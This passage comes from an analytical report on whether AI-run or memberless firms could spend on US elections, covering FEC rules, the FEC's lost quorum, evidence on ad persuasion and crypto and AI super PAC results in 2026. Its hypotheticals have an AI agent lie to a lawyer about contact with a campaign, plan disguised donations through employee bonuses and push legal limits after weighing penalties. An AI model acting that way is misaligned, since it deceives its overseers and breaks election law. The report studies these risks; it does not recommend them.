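Under the same regulation, a stockholder must have a beneficial interest in the stock, the power to direct any vote it carries, and the right to dividends. Bayern's strangers would not meet that definition if they got only a nominal sum for joining. Organizations without stock may ask their members for contributions instead, but the FEC recognizes a membership organization only if at least some members have the power to run it. In its fundraising rules, the FEC therefore already treats people with some control differently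 from people who are members in name only.

A memberless firm with no employees has nobody to ask for PAC donations. Its PAC may accept money from anyone who may lawfully give, but people rarely donate to, for example, a cloud-storage company's PAC without being asked. The firm could hire three salaried managers and ask them. Each may give $5,000 a year, so the PAC would raise at most $15,000 a year, plus whatever their families gave. The firm cannot add its own revenue, because a PAC may not make contributions with money from commercial transactions, and the firm may not repay donors through bonuses or expense accounts. The PAC would also need more than 50 donors before it could give a candidate the full $5,000 per election. Until then, its limit is $3,500.

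A company may control its PAC, and once people have contributed, the rules do not require a human to pick the candidates. An AI-managed Ridgeline could therefore run a full PAC with contributions from its shareholders and managers. It would have to tell employees what the fund is for and that they may refuse to contribute without reprisal. Employees might doubt that promise when it comes from the AI that sets their shifts.

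### The treasurer

The U.S. Code's *Organization of political committees* requires every political committee to have a treasurer and bars it from taking in or spending money while the post is vacant. The treasurer must sign the form that registers the committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration, Organization, and Recordkeeping by Political Committees* requires that form to name the person who keeps the books and list the committee's banks. These rules apply to super PACs and corporate PACs, but not to Ridgeline when it buys its own advertisements or gives to somebody else's super PAC.

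The rules for political committees might apply directly to some memberless firms. A group can become a political committee by spending more than $1,000 a year on federal elections, if elections are also its major purpose. A founder who left a fortune to software with orders to defeat certain senators would probably create such a group. The statute refers to a "group of persons", so the firm could argue that a company without people isn't one, but it would presumably not want to argue this while also claiming the rights of an association of citizens.

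The Federal Election Commission's *Committee treasurers* (2012) says that any U.S. citizen or green card holder can serve as a committee's treasurer without special qualifications, which implies that the treasurer must be a human being, not software. The Commission's *Statement of Policy Regarding Treasurers Subject to Enforcement Proceedings* (2005) describes committees as "artificial entities that can act only through their agents". The Commission therefore wanted "a live person" to whom it could send notices and attach liability. Both documents are guidance, and no court seems to have had to decide whether a treasurer must be human.

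Whether a treasurer must be human makes no practical difference if one person is willing to serve. A treasurer may appoint someone else, orally or in writing, to authorize spending, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Appointing a treasurer*. The commission's *Committee treasurers brochure* adds that staff, volunteers or consultants may do the bookkeeping and reporting. Software could presumably do most of that work while a person signs.

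The treasurer stays responsible, however. The FEC usually names the treasurer only as the committee's representative, in which case the committee pays any penalty. But it pursues treasurers personally if they knowingly break the law, recklessly neglect their duties, or deliberately avoid learning the relevant facts. A treasurer who signs whatever the software produces and intentionally leaves it unread fits the last description fairly well. He would owe any penalty himself, and a court order against him would still bind him at his next committee.

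The treasurer would also have some power over the firm, because the committee can't raise or spend money if he resigns and nobody replaces him. The FEC recommends naming an assistant treasurer to cover such gaps, so a prudent founder would find two willing people.

### Signing under penalty of perjury

A company that buys its own advertisements needs no treasurer, but it has to report the spending. Somebody must certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the company coordinated the advertisements with a candidate or party. A regulation quoted in the FEC's 2005 policy makes treasurers and "any other person required to file any report" personally responsible for the report's accuracy.

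Software can fill in the form and could probably submit it too, since an electronic filer signs by typing a name and using a password. But perjury means swearing to something one does not believe, and no authority has explained how that would apply to a program. Suppose instead that Ridgeline's lawyer signs after asking the agent whether it has been in touch with Ruiz's campaign, and the agent falsely answers no. If the lawyer had no reason to doubt the answer, she has not committed perjury, and the FEC would have a false report even though no person lied.

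### Giving in another person's name

The ban on giving in another person's name also forbids lending a name for that purpose or knowingly accepting such a gift, and it covers companies as well as individuals. A memberless firm therefore may not route its money through human donors by paying 500 people to send Ruiz $3,500 each. An AI agent could recruit and pay them without any staff, but any of them could later testify about the scheme.

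The founder's endowment is a harder case. If she gives an LLC $10 million on Monday and it sends the money to a super PAC on Friday, she looks like the real donor. If she endowed the company nine years ago so that it could run a business, a contribution it makes now looks like its own. The law is unclear between these extremes, even for ordinary companies. In 2011 a new company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney and dissolved within months. The FEC's commissioners split evenly over the case in 2016, so it ended without a penalty. The founder of a memberless firm could also argue in her defense that she no longer controlled the company and could not have told it to give.

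### When a foreign developer's model decides

The ban on foreign spending that the court upheld in *Bluman* also covers foreign governments and companies organized or based abroad. An FEC regulation also forbids foreign nationals from directing or controlling any company's decisions about election spending, or taking part in them even indirectly.

Suppose Ridgeline's agent runs on a model from a French developer and decides to spend $10 million against Paul Hale. The model is neither a person nor a company, so it isn't a foreign national. It is less clear whether the developer took part in the decision. Its engineers shaped how the model weighs reasons, and if they had trained it to oppose politicians who favor strict labor rules, they might have influenced the result more than any of Ridgeline's directors.

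But the developer has probably never heard of Ridgeline or Hale, and taking part in a decision normally requires knowing about it. The broad reading would also cover too much, because American AI developers employ foreign engineers too. If training a model counted as taking part in everything its users later decide, hardly any American company could use AI in decisions about its political spending. No authority has ruled on these questions, but a court would probably prefer the narrow reading for a general-purpose model, and the broad one if the developer had tuned the model for American campaigns or could change its instructions while it was spending.

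A foreign founder has a weaker defense than a foreign developer. If she tells a Delaware LLC's software which kinds of candidates to oppose and then ends her involvement, her instructions still govern each decision, and the money was also hers.

### Names for the bank and the tax office

Tax and banking rules also require a company to name a human being. The Internal Revenue Service gives a company a tax number only if it names a "responsible party", who must be an individual with their own taxpayer number. A founder could get the number before she withdraws from her LLC, but the company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days. Banks must identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing a company, along with anyone who owns a quarter of it or more. A memberless firm has no owners to identify, but the bank must still identify a manager.

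A person who only lends their name does not strictly qualify for either role, because both require real authority over the company. But a bank would have trouble detecting this if the paperwork gave the person a title and the power to sign.

If the firm wanted to conceal its spending through its own nonprofit, the nonprofit would need human directors. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, although one is enough, and some states require three for a nonprofit. The firm could avoid having to find directors by giving to an existing nonprofit. For advertising, Google and Meta both verify election advertisers and ask for documents from a human representative. Television and radio stations must keep a public file on political advertisements that lists the sponsor's chief executives or directors. A memberless firm would have to leave that entry blank or hire somebody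 to be listed, much as Andon Labs' founders signed the lease for the shop that Luna runs.

### Proving intent when software decided

The FEC can seek an ordinary civil penalty without proving that anyone meant to break the law. Larger penalties and criminal charges require a "knowing and willful" violation, which roughly means the violator knew the facts and recognized that the act was illegal. If such a violation involves $25,000 or more in a year, the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

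Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees know. Suppose Ridgeline's agent works out, without any employee planning it, that it can support Ruiz by paying drivers bonuses and suggesting that they donate the money. A prosecutor would look for a human who knew, such as a director who read the agent's weekly summary, or one who switched the summaries off after the first alarming one. The FEC's standard for treasurers, which treats recklessness and deliberate ignorance separately, would be a sensible model for judging such people, but it applies only to treasurers.

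The agent's records might be better evidence than prosecutors normally get. The agent might write in its log that the plan is illegal and that bonuses are hard to trace, and a human who wrote that would be in serious trouble. It is unclear whether a court would treat the log as Ridgeline's knowledge. A memberless firm has no one else whose knowledge could be attributed to it, so if the log doesn't count, the firm may be unable to commit a willful violation. It could still owe an ordinary civil penalty, and the state could try to dissolve it.

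### Two agents reading the same signals

Ruiz's campaign posts a note on its website saying that voters in three rural counties need to hear about highway repairs. Ridgeline's agent reads it and buys radio time there, and so does a rival trucking company's agent. The two firms have not coordinated in the legal sense, because outside spenders may plan together freely, as the super PACs in the Leading the Future network do.

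Each firm's link to Ruiz is also probably too weak to count as coordination. The FEC checks for a request from the campaign, the campaign's involvement in the advertisement, substantial discussion of it, or private information passed through a shared vendor or a former staff member. Information from a public source generally doesn't count. Two copies of one model might choose the same counties in the same week because they reason alike, and the test doesn't cover that.

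If Ruiz's campaign and Ridgeline hire the same AI service, and it uses the campaign's private plans to place Ridgeline's advertisements, the shared-vendor rule could apply even if no human passed anything on. If the campaign and Ridgeline each use an AI agent and the two message each other directly, a judge would have to decide whether they are also agents in the legal sense. The FEC defines a candidate's agent as a person with actual authority to act, and software isn't a person.

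### A commission that cannot rule

The FEC could settle several of these points by issuing an advisory opinion, a formal answer to someone planning a particular activity. That requires four of its six commissioners, and it has had fewer than four since the end of April 2025. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes New York Times reporting that the gap had lasted 19 months by early December 2026, the longest in half a century.

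The Federal Election Commission has two remaining commissioners, both Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that without a quorum the agency cannot open investigations, impose fines, write rules or issue advisory opinions. In the year before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has not voted to resolve any cases since, and its backlog grew from 154 to 307 in a year. President Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, enough to restore the quorum, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either.

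The five-year period for seeking civil penalties in court is close to expiring in 95 of the cases, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. Since 2010, the agency has shrunk from 356 employees to 255, while the campaign money it oversees has grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion.

In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the FEC to help keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and Commissioner Shana Broussard replied that the agency "cannot proceed". A founder who asked whether her memberless LLC may give to a super PAC would presumably get a similar letter.

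FEC staff still collect and publish reports, so disclosure continues for companies that file honestly. The Justice Department can prosecute without the FEC, but only for knowing and willful violations, which are the hardest kind to prove when software made the decision. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the agency rarely acted quickly even with a full commission, but the standstill has encouraged "more boundary-pushing". Software that weighed the likely penalty against the likely gain would also push the limits.

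### What each channel requires

One hired person with some formal authority could sign the reports, satisfy the bank, answer to the tax office and serve as a committee's treasurer. Only the corporate PAC needs people to give their own money.

| Channel | Human-run firm | AI-managed firm | Memberless firm | Humans required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Lawful | Lawful; no ruling on models from foreign developers | Probably lawful; no ruling on whether software can certify reports | One signer, who can be nominal |
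| Gift to a super PAC | Lawful, except for federal contractors | As for a human-run firm; no ruling on foreign models | Probably lawful; no ruling on how to attribute an LLC's gift without members | One bank contact; the super PAC has its own treasurer |
| Gift to a nonprofit | Lawful, unless it disguises the real donor of a contribution | As for a human-run firm; no ruling on foreign models | Probably lawful; no ruling on when the founder counts as the real donor | One bank contact; the nonprofit has its own directors |
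| Corporate PAC | Lawful | Lawful, with shareholders' and managers' money | Nobody to ask, unless the firm hires staff | A treasurer, who can be nominal, and real donors |

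## Whether outside spending decides elections

A memberless firm can lawfully do little in a federal election except buy advertisements or give money to groups that buy them. If such spending seldom changes who wins, the firm would have little influence over election results, however much money it had. It might still frighten legislators, but perhaps only while they believed its spending could make them lose.

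Big spenders encourage that belief by publishing their win rates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a 91 percent win rate for 2024. After the 2026 midterms, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Both figures may be accurate, but neither is evidence that the money changed any result.

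### Why win rates mislead

Suppose that Citizens for Better Roads, the fictional super PAC, buys advertisements in 50 House races. In 40 of them, it spends $50,000 per race supporting a candidate who is almost certain to win. In the other ten, it spends $2 million per race supporting a friendly incumbent, and the advertisements raise the incumbent's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent.

| Races | Spending per race | Chance of winning without the ads | Chance with the ads | Expected wins | Seats the ads added |
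|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 safe seats | $50,000 | 98% | 98% | 39.2 | 0 |
| 10 close races | $2 million | 40% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| All 50 | $440,000 on average | – | – | 44.2 | 1 |

The super PAC can expect its candidates to win 44 of 50 races, or 88 percent. If it had named the same candidates but spent none of its $22 million, it could have expected 43 wins.

The super PAC spent more on the troubled incumbents because they were in trouble, so somebody who compared spending with results would make the opposite mistake and think the advertisements did harm. The candidates with $2 million behind them won half the time, while those with $50,000 nearly always won. Both mistakes arise because spenders look at a candidate's chances before they decide how much to spend.

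Real spending follows much the same pattern as the invented table. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) lists $249.5 million from crypto and AI super PACs in 171 contests as of election day. Competitive races made up 26 percent of the contests and took 72 percent of the money, while safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests and took 18 percent. The crypto groups had spent about $150,000 supporting a candidate in each of 26 seats, which is too little to rescue a losing campaign but enough for the groups to count a victory as their own.

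### Experiments on persuading voters

To measure the effect of campaigning, a researcher needs to compare voters or races that differ only in how much campaigning they received. The most reliable way is to choose at random which voters a campaign contacts, then ask both groups how they will vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine that they ran in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers door to door.

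Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections, both in 40 older experiments and in nine new ones. The result held in competitive and uncompetitive races and at every level of government. Most of the evidence concerns mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, but they had fewer studies of it, and an AI-run firm would probably spend most of its money on that kind of advertising.

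The old objection that campaigns do persuade people but cancel each other out can't explain these results. The opposing campaign did not know which voters the researchers had picked, so it could not target its reply at only the voters who had heard the message.

Kalla and Broockman argue that by the autumn most voters have heard all they want to hear about the candidates, and nearly all of them choose by party. Early contact changed minds when researchers measured the effect right away, but the change faded before election day. Repeating the same contact in the last weeks usually had no effect.

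Kalla and Broockman (2017) found one exception in which persuasion lasted until the vote. When a candidate held an unusually unpopular position, a campaign could sometimes find voters who didn't know about it and would switch once they did. Polls and consumer data were not enough to find these voters, so Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to their summary, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting did. An AI agent could plausibly design and analyze such experiments, though it would have to hire the canvassers.

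### Television and less prominent races

A broadcast advertisement reaches far more people than a canvasser, so an effect too small to detect in most experiments could still decide a close race. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes a study by the political scientist Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors that looked for such effects in elections from 2000 to 2018. They covered more than 4,500 races, from the presidency to offices such as state treasurer, and measured how many more advertisements one party aired than the other in the last two months of each campaign.

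Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, so the researchers also compared neighboring counties in the same state on opposite sides of a television market's border. People in these counties choose between the same Senate candidates and are probably much alike, but they get their television from different cities, and one city's stations may carry many more Democratic advertisements than the other's. If the Democrat does better in the county that sees more of them than its political history would predict, the advertisements are the likely reason.

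Each airing of an advertisement had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the Senate and the House as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for lower statewide offices. Voters know less about these candidates, so an advertisement is more likely to teach them something. The advertisements seemed to work by changing opinions, and there was little sign that they brought one party's supporters to the polls.

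The effects were still small, and Vavreck told The New Republic that they also "go away quickly". Suppose Ridgeline's $10 million persuades one voter in a hundred to switch from Paul Hale to his opponent, which reduces Hale's lead by two percentage points. If he was going to win by one point, he now loses, but if he was going to win by twelve, he still wins by ten and Ridgeline has wasted its money. Christopher Warshaw, one of Vavreck's co-authors, said in an interview carried by BTPM (2022), a public broadcaster in western New York, that advertising rarely matters much but a few close races can decide who controls a legislature. He thought the spending on Georgia's Senate runoffs had produced enormous policy gains.

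The study counted advertisements by candidates, parties and outside groups together, so it can't show whether an outsider's advertisement works as well as a candidate's own. A study of *Citizens United* addresses corporate money more directly. The ruling overturned bans on corporate election spending in the states that had them and changed much less elsewhere, so economists could compare the two groups of states. In *The Business of American Democracy*, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) estimate that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. They also cite evidence that corporations spent significant sums there through the newly legal channels.

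The four-point increase is in the chance of winning, not the share of the vote. In 100 evenly matched races, Republicans would win about 54 instead of 50. That is a substantial effect for one court ruling, and it fits the finding that money matters more in races few people follow.

This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment. The states with bans were not a random sample, and if their voters were turning to the Republicans anyway, the estimate could include that shift as an effect of company spending. The estimate also includes everything else the ruling changed. For example, a strong candidate might have decided to run because she expected business groups to help her. An AI-run firm spending alone could not count on having the same effect as an entire state's business lobby.

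A firm that wanted to sway elections would have good reason to start with state legislatures, because those races get little attention and state legislators write the LLC statutes that a memberless firm depends on to exist.

### Why primaries are easier to move

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose. A Republican who would never vote for a Democrat still has to choose among four Republicans in a primary, and may know nothing about three of them.

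Primaries also have fewer voters. Spending $10 million comes to about $167 per voter in a primary with 60,000 voters, compared with about $29 in a general election with 350,000. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress.

The AI industry's strategists seem to have reasoned the same way. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries. The network thought its money was more effective in primaries, both at making candidates known and at shaping their views on AI policy.

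### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

Fairshake earned its reputation in 2024, when crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on races for 67 seats. They spent the most, $40.1 million, on the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately. Crypto groups also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democrats who won Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

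Much of the rest of the 2024 record was less impressive than it sounded. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reviewed the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase. Of these, 32 were incumbents, and 27 had started with at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million in 2026. White grouped this spending by type of contest and by whether the side the PACs favored won.

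| Contest | Spent on the winning side | Spent on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries, safe or likely favorites | $28.1 million (49 races) | – |
| Primaries, close races or underdogs | $30.8 million (11 races) | $17.9 million (6 races) |
| General election, safe or likely favorites | $10.4 million (31 races) | – |
| General election, close races or underdogs | $13.5 million (1 race) | $69.5 million (7 races) |

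In primaries that were in doubt, 63 percent of the money was on the winning side, compared with 16 percent in general elections that were in doubt. The gap is consistent with money influencing primaries more easily, but it would also appear if the groups were better at predicting primaries, or if conditions in November were bad for the candidates they favored.

Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. That total, 84 of 92, is close to the spokesman's count of 86 of 93. About half of the network's money went to losing causes.

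Reports of Fairshake's total spending differ, with White giving $154.5 million. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that Fairshake and its two affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Those amounts add up to White's figure when combined with the $13.5 million the network spent against an independent in Nebraska. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit says Fairshake spent $166 million, but The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the same amount to the whole crypto industry, so that figure probably includes other groups.

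The industry's largest loss was in Ohio, where Brown ran in a special election for the state's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent $64 million against him, including more than $40 million on advertisements supporting his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, but Brown won. The industry had spent over 50% more than it did against him there in 2024, and got the opposite result. In at least one of those two years, something other than crypto money mattered more.

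Fairshake also backed two House Republicans who lost, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin. Steil was an especially important ally for the industry because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. In Nebraska, the network helped another ally, Senator Pete Ricketts, win an unexpectedly hard race against the independent Dan Osborn.

Outside spending also failed in some primaries. In Illinois, crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate, but she won by nearly eight points.

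### Leading the Future and Public First

Of the AI industry's two networks, Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, and Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

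Leading the Future's win rate was 85 percent and Public First's was 59 percent, but these rates are not a fair comparison of how effective the two networks were. Leading the Future spread its money over many safe seats, while Public First chose fewer candidates. No published tally seems to sort all of either network's candidates by how safe they were.

The spending totals are also hard to compare. NDTV Profit reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Together that is at least $117 million, yet White, whose tracker counts advertising for and against candidates for Congress, found only $79 million in federal races from all AI-focused super PACs. The larger totals probably include other spending, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida and the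 $3 million that Public First passed to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. White's figure is therefore the safer guide to direct spending on congressional races.

Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

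In the close races, the results mostly followed party lines. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. It also spent over $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who held his seat. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an author of that state's AI law. Public First also spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican who won his primary but lost in November, in a district redrawn to favor his party.

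Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that he will govern as his donors want. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores came second in his June primary in Manhattan, the most expensive contest for both networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

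The two networks' figures add up to about $23 million. Sledge's count from federal records is $21.3 million, and Fortune earlier reported $27 million for the two sides. White's totals work out to about $27 million in spending in the district by all the crypto and AI groups she tracks, so Fortune may have included groups outside the two networks.

Bores lost even though AI money favored him by nearly two to one, with $15 million spent for him and $8 million against him. Leading the Future's supporters could still cite the race as proof that outside money can end a career, and it may have done so. Attacks might work better than praise, or Public First might have spent so much because Bores was already losing. He could also have lost for reasons unrelated to either network. One result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

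The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future did decide the race, it defeated one legislator without electing someone who disagreed with him on AI safety.

The victory also had other drawbacks. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilized advocates of AI safety, and that Greg Brockman canceled his second donation amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. A memberless firm would have no employees or friends to argue against its next donation, and nobody to warn that the last one had backfired.

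### The defeat of Darline Graham

Leading the Future made one large bet on a competitive general election, in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network's allies spent heavily on Darline Graham, the Republican senator Trump had picked for the race, in the final weeks after she began to look vulnerable. She received 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

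The published totals for this race range from $2 million to $4.8 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation counted only American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, which spent more than $2 million. NDTV Profit and White put the AI money at about $4.1 million. White published her figure the morning after the election, so it may leave out some of the last reports. Stan and UA.News give a total of $4.8 million, which covers American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network.

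Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline". The AI industry's help was easy to use against Graham, but it is uncertain whether it hurt her. The advertisements may have worked, and she might have lost by more without them.

### The national swing and the hostility to AI

Republicans did badly almost everywhere in November 2026. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular interest in crypto or AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its biggest races. Elon Musk spent over $200 million supporting a Texas Senate candidate who lost.

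Crypto groups had put $125.5 million into helping Republicans and $45 million into helping Democrats, so they were bound to do badly in a year when voters swung against Republicans. That swing alone could explain most of their losses in November. They also don't deserve full credit for their wins in 2024, which was a good year for Republicans. Slotkin's and Gallego's wins are better evidence that crypto money affects results, since both won as Democrats in states that Trump carried, but many other groups also spent money on those races.

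Outside spending was also only part of the money in these contests. The Straits Times reports that Democratic candidates in key Senate races, including the winners in Texas and Michigan, raised and spent far more than their opponents. If a candidate has $50 million less than an opponent, a super PAC that spends $5 million to help may do little more than narrow the gap.

A better test would compare Republicans backed by crypto or AI money with similar Republicans who were not. If both groups' vote shares fell by about the same amount from 2024, the money probably did very little. Nobody appears to have published that comparison yet. Without it, the 2026 results show that very large sums of outside money can fail to protect a candidate from a national swing, but not how many votes the money moved.

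Hostility to AI is harder to separate from the swing. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote a Republican lobbyist and the founder of a group that wants stricter AI rules, who both thought the issue had hurt Republicans. But advocacy groups have reasons to credit their own issue, and Republicans with no visible link to AI also lost.

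The hostility would still matter to an AI-run firm. Leading the Future's help was awkward for a candidate to accept even though humans run the group, and a company run by software would be much easier to attack. If it advertised against Dana Ruiz under its own name, she could tell voters that a machine was trying to choose their senator, and she might well raise more money by doing so than the firm had spent. The firm would probably do better to give its money to a super PAC with a name that draws little attention.

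## Whether corporate money changes laws without personal contact

Even if a company's campaign money seldom changes who wins elections, it might still affect laws if legislators consider that money when writing them. For an AI-run firm, this would have to happen without legislators meeting anyone from the firm. No study has tested this directly, because the companies whose money researchers have tracked also had executives and lobbyists. But if those companies got little for their money, a firm that had only money to offer would probably get even less.

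### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American politics had so little money in it. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and regulatory costs were at stake. If politicians were selling policy, they were charging very little for it. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same mismatch a generation later.

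| Industry | Gave to candidates and parties | Policy in its favor | Policy dollars per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in procurement contracts | about 10,000 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
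| Dairy producers | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion in price supports | about 770 |
| Sugar producers | $192,000 (1985) | More than $5 billion over five years | about 26,000 |

These ratios exaggerate what the donations buy. A defense contractor has to pay to build the aircraft, and Congress would buy aircraft even without donations. The sugar figure depends on one economist's estimate that, without the industry's donations, the House would have ended the subsidy by 210 votes to 203 instead of keeping it by 267 to 146.

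Companies also gave less than they would have if each dollar had really earned them thousands. Only 60 percent of the Fortune 500 had a PAC in 2000. Corporate PACs gave a legislator about $1,400 on average, and only 4 percent of all PAC contributions came close to the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that campaign money had very little effect on legislators' votes. In the nearly 40 earlier studies they reviewed, about three in four estimates showed either no significant effect on votes or an effect opposite to the one expected. They then ran their own test, using the scores that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave House members from 1978 to 1994 for voting with business. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on the 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.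 When they compared only the same legislator's scores between years with more and less money, the effect disappeared.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that most political giving resembles charitable giving, in that people donate because they care about politics or because a friend asked them. Ninety-four top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the share of national income that the country spent on campaigns. In races for governor, campaign spending rose with voters' incomes but was not independently related to the size of the state's budget. The researchers were less sure why companies give. Some companies may get a modest return or access, and some managers may simply like meeting famous politicians.

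An AI agent presumably gets no personal benefit from dinner with a senator. If company giving is mostly a perk for managers, an agent told to raise profits would cut all but the spending that raised them. So low spending by human-run companies is a poor guide to how much an AI-run firm would spend, though it is still some evidence of what the money buys. The evidence also dates from a time when companies could not use treasury money to urge a vote for or against a federal candidate.

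### How an unspent dollar can have influence

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that companies' low spending doesn't show that they have little influence. A candidate may support a policy that a company favors so that the company won't fund her opponent. The company then keeps its money, so researchers who look for a payment won't find one.

In the model, two candidates care only about winning, and a company cares only about one policy, which voters dislike. The company first announces what it will give each candidate, depending on what both of them promise. The candidates then decide how much to concede, the company pays, and the voters choose. A candidate will concede as long as conceding would lose her fewer votes than refusing.

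In the simplest version, with everything measured in votes, the most a candidate will concede equals the threat, plus what the company spends for her, minus what it spends for her opponent. Ridgeline Freight has $10 million, enough to move the margin in Paul Hale's race by two percentage points. At that rate, $500,000 of advertising moves it by a tenth of a point.

The table shows what Ridgeline could get from each candidate, assuming Hale's chance of winning is fixed. Each concession is measured by the points the candidate would lose by making it.

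| Ridgeline's plan | Most Hale concedes | Most his opponent concedes | Expected from the winner, Hale 50% likely to win | Expected from the winner, Hale 90% likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing, threaten both | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Spend $2 million for Hale | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 2 points | 2.3 points |
| Spend all $10 million for Hale | 4 points | 0 points | 2 points | 3.6 points |

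Ridgeline would have to spend $12 million on Hale and $8 million on his opponent to get the second row's concessions with gifts alone. With the threat, it spends $2 million. In an even race, it doesn't spend because it would gain nothing. When Hale is the clear favorite, it does better by spending on him, since his promise is more likely to take effect.

Chamon and Kaplan checked these predictions against PAC contributions in House races from 1984 to 1990. They focused on PACs that divided their money between the parties, which suggests an interest in policy more than in who governs. These PACs almost never funded both sides of one race. Even in the closest contests, only about 7 percent of their money was matched by a gift to the other side, whereas older models predicted an even split. The PACs also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races. But a PAC that only wanted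 to stay friendly with the likely winner would give in much the same way, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone felt threatened.

Tobacco industry donations are a more direct sign of retaliation. The industry's PACs gave 49 percent of their money to Democrats in 1990 and 21 percent in 1998, after Democrats had backed laws and lawsuits against the industry. The PACs' total giving rose almost fourfold.

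Low spending is consistent with the theory whether companies have great influence or none. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that *Citizens United* would increase companies' influence, but that large companies might spend less because their threats would be stronger. Researchers therefore have to test the prediction by looking at policy rather than spending totals.

### What an AI-run firm would need to make a threat

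To fear a company's money, a legislator has to know that the money exists, what the company wants, and that it has carried out threats before. A firm could easily show that the money exists by putting $10 million in a super PAC, whose reports show its balance, or by publishing its own accounts, but it would have to give up secrecy.

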